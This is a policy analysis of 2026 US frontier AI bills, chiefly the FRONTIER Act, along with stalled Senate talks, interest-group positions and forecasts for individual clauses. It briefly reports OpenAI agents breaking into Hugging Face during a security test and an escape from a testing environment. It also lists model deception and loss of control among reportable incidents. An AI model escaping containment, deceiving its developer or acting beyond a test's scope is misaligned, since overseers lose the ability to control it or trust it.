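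Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all led by Republicans, passed chatbot laws in 2026, so Republican legislators can still regulate AI when the subject is children. Frontier bills have had fewer local defenders. In Tennessee and Nebraska, the most prominent campaigners worked for the same national AI safety groups that had lobbied in Utah. An Ohio bill that would deny AI legal personhood is closer to what religious leaders have asked for, but it would put no duties on frontier developers. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, planned to ask the White House for its views once the text was ready.

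The threat of losing federal broadband money was enough to make Virginia legislators hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). By then, the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. As of June, the White House had given no sign of suing any state or withholding its funding over an AI law.

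## Federal frontier AI bills in 2026: who stands where

The White House told Utah's legislators that regulating frontier AI was not a state's job. In Congress, members of both parties proposed during 2026 to audit the largest developers, let the government block a dangerous model, and pause advanced AI altogether, but none of these proposals had become law by early December. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors rewrote an earlier draft to satisfy some of the groups that had attacked it.

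### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. The new 74-page bill deals only with catastrophic risk. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined as sponsors. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

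The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

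A company's duties grow with its size, and each tier adds to the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
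| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the safety plan is good enough |

An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan. That means little if the plan is vague, which is the main weakness of California's SB 53. A verifier checks whether the plan achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

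That test may be easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a verifier thought a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year. If customers gained $20 billion a year from the model, the company could argue that it passed comfortably. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement. The company would choose its own licensed verifier. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and gives them immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct.

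The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. These incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, cited an escape from a testing environment that week as something companies shouldn't be able to keep to themselves. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," so a company could argue that agents misbehaving in a test it had started were still under its control. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models.

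The size tests leave two gaps. A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would need neither a safety plan nor an auditor. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, as Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

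### The power to stop a model

The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend work on a model, or stop using or selling it, after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding.

The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final order lasting 90 days. One emergency could therefore stop a model for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. A company couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

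In return, the bill would limit the government's power over the companies by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. To stop a model for that reason, a president would have to go through the commerce secretary's written findings and, in the end, a judge.

### What the states would lose

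Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, having outsiders check their work, and reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill that includes independent audits as the laws the sponsors had in mind.

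The new bill would override much less state law than the June draft. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring companies to summarise their training data, according to the Washington Examiner. That law would probably survive under the new bill because it isn't about catastrophes. Section 9(c) also protects general laws that don't single out AI developers, state rules on how businesses use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on what state governments buy. Under the new bill, Utah could have required the child protection plans Doug Fiefia proposed, but not his plans for catastrophes.

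The new ban also lasts longer, because section 9 has no end date. A state that thought the federal rules too weak in 2035 could not regulate frontier developers in these areas unless Congress changed the law.

States would keep a role in enforcement. Any state attorney general could sign up to receive incident reports and sue companies for up to $1 million per violation per day, but a lawsuit by the US attorney general over the same violation would pause the state's case. This matters to anyone who doubts that the current administration would enforce the law.

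In June, more than 130 groups said Congress should override state laws only in return for much stronger protection. The bill comes close to meeting that condition for the subjects it covers. It requires faster reports and larger fines than California does, adds outside checks and lets the government stop a model. It doesn't meet the groups' other condition, that states should be free to add to the federal rules.

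### Proposals that go further

The other proposals of 2026 mostly differ over when the government could stop a model.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety plans, hire auditors and report incidents | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | Before release, if it judged the model unsafe |
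| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Give the government access for testing | Before release, if the developer refused to take part |
| Amodei's outline | Assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company | During training, if it judged the training too risky |
| Sanders's pause | Stop developing advanced AI | At once |

Three senators negotiated the Senate draft: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The draft would have let the government block the release of certain models, though companies could have challenged a block in federal court. The draft also contained a duty of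 care and would have overridden state AI laws.

The duty of care was narrower than KOSA's. It covered catastrophes rather than depression or eating disorders, so officials would rarely have had to decide which opinions were harmful. But someone would still have had to decide which precautions were reasonable for an event that had never happened.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal wanted the government to examine models before release. In mid-September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their proposal for frontier models, which dates from September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine companies at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. Companies would have to submit to the tests but not pass them,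 so the proposal would protect the public less than the phrase "testing before release" implies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his own list in November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides the measures in the table, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, called for a general pause, which Amodei opposed.

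Democrats also proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would set up an AI safety board. On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

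### Why the Senate talks stalled

Talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on an AI safety bill looked promising for about a week in September 2026, then stalled. An Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning about the technology had done much to get the senators moving, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September Cruz was complaining that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and said his committee could now take it up only after the election.

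The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them. Cruz described the subject of the talks as biological and nuclear threats, a narrower concern than losing control of a model. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not one of the three negotiators and made her concerns public on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, wrote that the disagreement was over how far the bill should go. Cantwell's objections mattered because the bill would have had to go through her committee and would have needed Democratic votes to end a filibuster.

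Disagreements with Anthropic may also have delayed a Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* cites anonymous Punchbowl sources, who said the disagreements put the senators' agreement on hold. This is surprising because Anthropic had called for regulation more loudly than any of its rivals, though it had also objected to SB 1047 while wanting a law. It isn't clear whether Anthropic thought the senators' draft was too strict or too weak.

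President Trump's opposition was a larger problem than any one company's. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his resistance to regulation as a reason agreement was so hard to reach. In the same month, he and a group of AI executives settled on a voluntary accord. It needed no vote, so no committee chair or senator could block it, and outside groups had no bill to amend. It also created no penalties, and neither a company that ignored it nor a president who lost interest in it would break the law. The accord gave senators who doubted the need for legislation a convenient reason to wait.

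Congress also had little time. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, and the committee approved KOSA on 5 August. A popular bill about children thus took the place of a harder bill about frontier models, much as Utah's leaders offered a chatbot bill instead of HB 286. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Other House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). On the day of Trahan's appeal, Everett and Gold judged that the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026), and Congress left without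 acting.

Outside groups seem to have had little to do with the stall. The negotiators never published a text, so these groups had no clause to oppose and no vote to score. Schattschneider described this tactic of keeping a fight small, but privacy also made it easy for the senators to walk away, since voters couldn't see exactly what they had given up.

In Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, a source said a framework from Congress could pass if Trump endorses it and "squashes some of the [Steve] Bannons of the world." The source evidently expected conservative populists to fight a compromise, even though Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked in May for powerful models to need approval before release. If a bill overrode state laws and demanded little of AI companies, populists would have had reason to object to both.

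### Where the outside groups stand

The FRONTIER Act's strongest support comes from policy specialists. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, had objected to the June draft's override of state laws. It now backs the bill because the sponsors narrowed that override, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, also changed its position. Its policy director, Nat Purser, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its auditing provisions, though she still wanted improvements, according to a press release copied by Capitol Releases.

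Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had published the state lawmakers' letter against the June draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining override and says that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The whistleblower claim is slightly too harsh, because the bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence, which would include employees. But that channel doesn't cover broken safety plans, and the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired. California's law does protect them, and that protection would probably survive section 9, which is about what developers must disclose. Employees in most other states would have nothing similar.

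These groups understand the bill well, but they can't pressure many legislators. Membership groups can, but their views on the FRONTIER Act are mostly unclear.

| Group | What it has said about related measures | Position on the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public Knowledge | Objected to the override in the June draft | Supports |
| AVERI | Had concerns about the June draft | Praises it, wants improvements |
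| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Published the state lawmakers' letter against the June draft | Prefers it to the draft, wants major changes |
| AFL-CIO | Opposed both attempts to ban state AI laws in 2025 | Unclear |
| Teamsters | Opposed the 2025 ban; want people kept in driverless trucks | Unclear |
| ACLU and EFF | Oppose overriding state AI laws; also oppose KOSA | Unclear |
| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression | Opposed the House's KIDS Act on free speech grounds | Unclear |
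| Catholic bishops | Want AI guardrails and support KOSA | No known endorsement |
| National Association of Evangelicals | Opposed the 2025 attempts to ban state AI laws | No known endorsement |
| Parents' groups | Supported Utah's HB 286, which included child protection plans | Unclear |
| Bannon's allies | Want models approved before release; opposed the 2025 ban | Unclear |
| Gun rights groups | No known position on any frontier AI bill | No known position |

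Some of those with unclear positions may not be neutral. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and the EFF all defended the states' power to regulate AI in 2025, and section 9 takes part of that power away. But the override that unions and consumer advocates attacked in June was much broader, so their objections may not apply to this one. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when asked about the June draft, and a narrower version may not satisfy him if he objects to preemption itself.

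The sponsors had in effect removed the clauses that drew complaints in the June draft. Unions and civil rights groups had worried about state laws on jobs and discrimination, parents about chatbots, and songwriters about copies of their voices. Section 9 leaves most state laws on these subjects in place. Colorado's sponsors responded the same way to complaints about abortion and mushrooms in 2025, and it worked on the groups they meant to satisfy.

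One phrase in section 9(c) might still bring some of them back. The section protects state rules on how businesses use AI only if the rules put no obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release." A state rule requiring developers to test hiring models for racial bias before release would fall outside that protection. The law probably wouldn't override the rule anyway, because section 9(b) covers only catastrophic risks, and bias isn't one. But a company could argue in court that it does, and civil rights groups spent 2025 fighting over a phrase in the Blackburn deal that was no clearer.

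### The companies that ask for regulation

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture," meaning that a company was using the law to protect itself from competitors. Someone applying Yandle's theory would make the same accusation.

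The details only partly support it. Rich companies can more easily afford outside testing and resident evaluators. But the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would mostly slow down whichever company was in the lead. The companies gain more clearly from the parts of the FRONTIER Act that replace state laws and limit what the president can do, which an executive could support without caring about safety.

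The industry is also divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation, while the company's chief executive backs a slowdown.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

In September, Sanders and Bannon both appeared at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly. The coalition is unusually mixed, since Sanders is a democratic socialist who sees AI chiefly as a way for billionaires to replace workers, while Bannon helped put Trump in the White House.

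Bannon and Sanders agree on more than a dislike of technology companies. In October 2025, Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Sanders's pause rests on a similar idea, that the companies shouldn't decide for themselves how fast to go. Both men would therefore hold companies back even if no model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model only if it judged that the model posed such a risk.

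Sharing a platform did not commit Bannon or Sanders to a bill, and their proposals would need different laws. In May, Bannon's allies asked for a system in which officials would examine each model and approve the acceptable ones. Those officials would serve under Trump until January 2029, and Sanders has little reason to trust them with the decision. A pause would avoid that dispute because officials would decide only which models it covered, not which were safe. But it would bind every frontier developer at once, and Trump opposes much milder rules.

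They would also struggle to agree on the rest of an AI law. Sanders wants workers to share in the gains from automation, which would mean taxes or labour rules that few of Bannon's Republican allies in Congress would vote for. These disagreements don't matter as long as Sanders and Bannon only have to oppose a federal bill that is weak or overrides the states.

Few senators would support everything Sanders or Bannon wants, but Hawley has already joined a Democrat, Blumenthal, in backing compulsory testing. Their bill is therefore the closest Congress has to one that both wings could vote for, though it would require much less than either Sanders or Bannon asked for.

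### What the midterms changed

From January, Thune will no longer control the Senate's agenda and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who criticised the September talks, is next in line for the chair and could hold hearings on a stricter bill. Cruz could still object to unanimous consent on the floor, as he did to Warner's bill.

Hawley is an obvious first candidate for the four Republican votes that Democrats will need to end a filibuster, but a bill will probably need Trump's signature too. A source told Semafor that a deal in the weeks before the election depended on Trump's endorsement, and the same will be true for the next two years.

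The FRONTIER Act was still in two House committees in September, when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after its introduction. Trahan proposed a revision on 19 November, weeks before the bill lapses. She and Obernolte will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and Warner, Hawley and Blumenthal will have to do the same with theirs. New York's frontier AI law, which the FRONTIER Act would largely override, takes effect on 1 January.

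## What the pattern predicts for each part of a frontier AI law

Sponsors who reintroduce frontier AI bills in January will have to decide again which clauses to include. Past fights offer some guidance, because the outside groups that most affected a bill's fate were often reacting to a single provision.

### The rule and its weak points

Five premises fit most of these fights, though each has exceptions.

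1. Groups mobilise over clauses that touch their central interest. Rocky Mountain Gun Owners fought Colorado's 2025 social media bill over its definition of a firearm. But some groups join without any such clause. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed California's SB 1047, which did nothing for actors, and a pottery centre signed the letter against the Great American AI Act. A governor can disappoint supporters like these cheaply, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047, so the premise is better at predicting who will fight hard than who will sign a letter.

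2. Discretion over content unites opponents. KOSA has critics among both gay rights advocates and opponents of abortion because each side fears officials chosen by the other. Yet the Senate passed KOSA almost unanimously in 2024 with that discretion in it, and Brazil's child protection law of 2025 also leaves platforms to judge some content. Opponents can unite and still lose, especially when the subject is children.

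3. Blocking takes less agreement than passing. The groups that defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws never had to decide what states should do instead. But supporters of a law don't need to share reasons either. Feminists and religious conservatives helped pass FOSTA-SESTA because they agreed on what it should contain. And a bill that a coalition blocks may have been dying anyway.

4. Narrow texts keep outsiders away. Colorado enacted a social media law in 2026 after its sponsor cut it down to police hotlines and search warrants. However, a narrow text also has fewer defenders. Parents' groups backed Utah's HB 286 because it covered children as well as catastrophes. A bill about nothing but audits might never anger a gun owner or a pastor, and still die because hardly anyone outside AI policy cares whether it passes.

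5. An executive can override a broad coalition. Newsom vetoed two driverless truck bills that had passed almost unanimously. Executives have more trouble getting a law passed, and Congress left the ban on state AI laws out of the 2025 defence bill even though Trump had asked for it.

Trump has had more success in court, where outside groups have no vote to influence. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Legislators have since moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

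The premises suggest that a clause endangers a bill most when it affects a well-organised group and has few defenders. Giving officials discretion over content increases the danger by adding opponents from the other side. The rule helps predict who will get involved, but not whether they will win.

### A forecast for each clause

The table applies the rule to nine clauses that sponsors of a frontier AI law have proposed or could add. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and alter.

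| Clause | Likely supporters | Likely opponents | Precedent | The forecast is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI safety groups, Bannon's allies | Some developers, free-market groups | SB 1047 required tests; Newsom vetoed it | A large union or church campaigns hard over a bill that does little else |
| Power to block a model | AI safety groups, Bannon's allies | Developers, free speech groups, anyone who distrusts the officials in office | House Republicans refused to give the FTC KOSA's duty of care | Officials could block models for vague harms, and only one political side objects |
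| Duty of care | Parents, child safety groups | Developers; also the ACLU, the EFF and anti-abortion groups if the harms include mental illness | KOSA passed the Senate in 2024 and stalled in the House | Free speech groups fight a duty limited to catastrophes as hard as they fought KOSA |
| Incident reporting | AI safety groups, state attorneys general | Few, unless reports include users' conversations | Newsom signed SB 53 | Privacy or gun groups oppose a bill that covers only faults in models |
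| Limits on what models may say about weapons | Everytown, prosecutors | Gun rights groups, free speech groups | A gun group probably helped to save the Colorado governor's 2025 veto | The NRA stays neutral on a bill that names firearms and has left committee |
| Identity checks on users | Some child safety groups, police | ACLU, EFF, gun owners, abortion rights groups | The ACLU opposed the KIDS Act partly over age checks; the House passed it | Civil liberties groups accept checks on everyone who uses a chatbot |
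| Limits on open-weight models | National security officials, some AI safety groups | Open-source developers, researchers, the EFF, some technology companies | A mixed coalition fought California's 3D printer bill, which legislators weakened | Only companies object |
| Preemption | Developers, the White House | State officials of both parties, unions, civil rights groups | Congress twice left out a ban on state AI laws in 2025 | The AFL-CIO and most state attorneys general accept an override with no end date |
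| Right to sue | Trial lawyers, parents, victims' groups | Developers, business groups, perhaps gun makers | Anti-trafficking groups got it restored to FOSTA | Parents' groups back a law that takes away their existing right to sue |

The forecasts for preemption and weapons information are the best supported, because the likely opponents have fought similar clauses more than once. The forecasts for testing and open-weight models are closer to guesses.

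The table lists so few groups for the testing clause because requiring a company to test its model doesn't threaten anyone's job, guns or religious speech. The list would change depending on what the tests cover. A test of whether a model helps people make a virus affects hardly anyone outside the industry. Civil rights groups might also ask for a test of racial bias, and conservatives who think rules against bias make AI models give false answers would then have a reason to oppose the whole bill.

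Even limited preemption is a problem for sponsors. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) all opposed the override of state law in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Anthropic, which might have gained from a single national standard, wanted courts to read any override narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour, as Jung notes. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override is the best available test of the forecast, because the AFL-CIO and the ACLU have not made their views on it clear.

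Identity checks could produce the oddest coalition, with gun owners and abortion rights groups both opposed. Some people want developers to know who is using the strongest models, since those models can help with hacking or biology. But gun owners have begun to worry that the police will learn what they ask. *Could Asking ChatGPT About Guns Put You on Law Enforcement's Radar?* (Edwards, 2026) raised that possibility on the gun rights site Bearing Arms on 3 December. Abortion rights groups had a similar fear about the data that Colorado's 2024 social media bill would have made companies keep. A sponsor could avoid most of this opposition by requiring checks only for customers who want special access to, say, tools for designing viruses.

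Limits on open-weight models may be settled with little help from outside groups. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said he expects a "collision course" between these models and the national security agencies. The Trump administration relies on developers to make models refuse dangerous requests or to screen the requests with separate software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those safeguards. Leicht thought a recent letter defending open models was well timed because such models had not yet done serious damage. If one does, the president may act before the EFF or anyone else can organise.

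Families suing over harm to children are more likely to join the fight over preemption than the one over the liability clause. They would lose more from a federal law that blocked their lawsuits than they would gain from a new right to sue over catastrophes. In Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, Adam Billen of Encode forecast that court judgments and settlements over harm to children would affect the industry far more than new legislation.

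### An audit bill gains a gun clause

Suppose a senator introduces a bill in 2027 whose only provision requires the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors. AI safety groups support it, a few trade associations complain about the cost, and the Democratic-led Commerce Committee approves it. All 56 Democrats and eight Republicans plan to vote for it, for a total of 64 votes, four more than needed to end a filibuster.

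Before the committee votes, a Democrat who works closely with gun control groups adds a clause requiring audited models to refuse requests for "information that could help a person make or modify a weapon." The idea has support, since Everytown has made chatbots a priority and prosecutors asked AI companies for something similar this month. The sponsor accepts the clause as a small addition that will please some colleagues.

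Gun rights groups now have a reason to read a bill about auditing, because the clause would make AI companies judge which questions about guns are dangerous and have an auditor check whether they had refused enough of them. These groups already have complaints about AI. In February, the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, told its members in *Grassroots Alert* (2026) that chatbots were amplifying misinformation about guns. In October, Miller (2026) questioned whether AI companies would treat gun owners fairly in *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?*

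The committee is the earliest place to stop the bill, and the NRA has experience rallying its members at that stage. After Washington State's House passed a 3D printing ban, NRA-ILA alerted members to the Senate committee hearing. But a Democratic-controlled committee is unlikely to reject a gun control clause, so the audit bill will probably reach the floor with the clause intact.

Free speech groups join the opposition next. The words "could help" might require a model to refuse a hunter who asks how to adjust a rifle, or a novelist who wants to describe a gunsmith's workshop. The ACLU and the EFF could oppose the clause without taking any position on gun ownership. Companies that dislike audits could avoid mentioning them and send the text to anyone likely to be angry about the clause, as Schattschneider would expect of the losing side.

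The bill is most likely to fail at the cloture vote to end debate. If a gun group announces that it will score that vote, each of the eight Republicans has to decide whether requiring audits is worth a worse rating and possibly a primary opponent. Five defections would leave 59 votes, one short of cloture, and the bill would stall. The Colorado gun group needed only three defections, but that was in a state house. The Senate count is hypothetical, though any realistic count would leave the bill dependent on a few Republicans.

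If the bill survived cloture and passed the House, Trump could still veto it. His Justice Department has proposed 34 changes to firearms regulations that gun rights groups welcomed, and representatives of the NRA and Gun Owners of America stood beside officials at the announcement, according to Michigan Public's *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump administration* (2026). Trump might have signed a plain audit bill, but the clause would give him a popular reason to veto this one, and Democrats would be 11 votes short of overriding him.

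The sponsor could probably save the bill by limiting the clause to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which gun owners have no reason to defend. Gun control groups would be disappointed, but few Democrats would vote against audits because of that. The change would have to come early, because Senate leaders may not spend another week on a bill that has failed once. A separate bill would be even safer. James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who supports gun rights and is suing OpenAI, might even back one that covered only instructions for planning an attack.

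Gun groups might ignore a clause that never mentions firearms, as they seem to have ignored the definition in Colorado's 2024 bill. But a sponsor shouldn't count on that, because gun groups now follow AI much more closely.

### Why frontier AI may not fit the pattern

AI companies have been unusually willing to ask for rules. Even the Chamber of Progress, which opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). In most of the earlier fights, a losing industry gained by recruiting outsiders. If the largest AI developers accept a bill, nobody with their resources has a reason to recruit allies such as gun clubs. But many of these developers want a national standard to replace state laws, which draws in unions, governors and civil rights groups without anyone recruiting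 them.

Public concern is also much higher than it was about printer software or platform data. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails on AI and 74 percent don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). This makes it risky to oppose every AI bill. But the poll hardly helps a legislator choose between clauses, because people who want guardrails may be thinking of the chatbots their children use or their own jobs.

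Concern may not turn into pressure on legislators either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country study, tested how people responded to competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved policy opinions in the expected direction, but made people less willing to take political action and less likely to support the most extreme petitions. The study offers this as a partial explanation for why politicians hesitate to campaign on the subject. Messages about catastrophe might work differently.

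National security can take outside groups out of the process. Leicht said on ChinaTalk that banks became alarmed about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and contacted the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then became heavily involved in AI policy, without any union, church or parents' group having to agree on a text. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, remarked that an administration publicly committed to doing nothing had intervened dramatically.

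Leicht thought the event that prompted the result had shaped it too much. If defenders get a new model early, they can repair their software before attackers have the model. A head start would help much less against a model that can design new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines for every possible disease. A law written after a different scare might have a different bias.

The hardest difference to assess is that model testing has no large, settled group of voters who would reward or punish a legislator over it. Leicht doubts that one will form, because hacking seems abstract to most people and he can think of few accidents short of a catastrophe that would frighten voters enough to act.

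Campaigners are trying to build a coalition anyway. In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A month earlier, more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Such groups can agree on a request like this more easily than on almost any other demand.

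A letter to Senate leaders on 16 September went further. The signers asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules (text in ARI 2026). The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, signed alongside Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. This is the best evidence that such groups can agree on what a law should require as well as on what to block.

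The signers are still some way from agreeing on a bill. The letter leaves open which agency would write the standards, what they would require and what would happen to a company that broke them. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and the EFF did not sign. Public Knowledge did, even though it supports the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. Some signers may therefore accept much less than they asked for, which would make a deal easier to reach but could split the group.

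### Can safety advocates and populists stay allied?

Leicht has made the most detailed forecasts. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (January 2026), he expected deadlock until the midterms, then a short opportunity to pass a law in the new Congress. He thought this opportunity would close as the presidential primaries approached, from about late 2027, because candidates who want to campaign on an issue don't want a compromise to settle it first.

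This forecast has held up well where events have tested it. Congress passed no frontier AI law before the midterms. Leicht also expected the White House to tie preemption to child safety, which it did with its KOSA offer in June, and he thought Alex Bores would probably lose his primary. More boldly, he expects Trump to sign whatever AI law Congress passes, because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance, who hopes to be president. If Leicht is right, Trump is less of an obstacle than he was in 2026.

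Leicht (2026) is much more pessimistic about the alliance itself. In April, he argued in *Seductive Salience* that opponents of the ban on state AI laws won because they only had to dislike the ban, and that their differences were showing now that they had to say what they wanted. He thinks laws on frontier models need precise wording, which public campaigns tend to ruin. He advises negotiating them quietly before politicians attach them to arguments about jobs or billionaires.

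In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warned in September 2025 that a mass movement would drift towards causes with more voters behind them, such as jobs and the environment. A movement needs demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful safety rules change as the technology does. A campaign for one computing threshold, for example, could end up defending it after it no longer identified the dangerous models. He preferred groups that speak for one constituency on one problem, such as artists on copyright.

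In the dispute over a pause, people worried about jobs want companies to stop putting AI into workplaces, and would not much mind if developers kept building stronger models in private. People worried about losing control of AI fear that private development. A law written to protect workers could therefore leave the danger of losing control untouched, or increase it by moving more of the most advanced work inside the companies, where outsiders can't see it.

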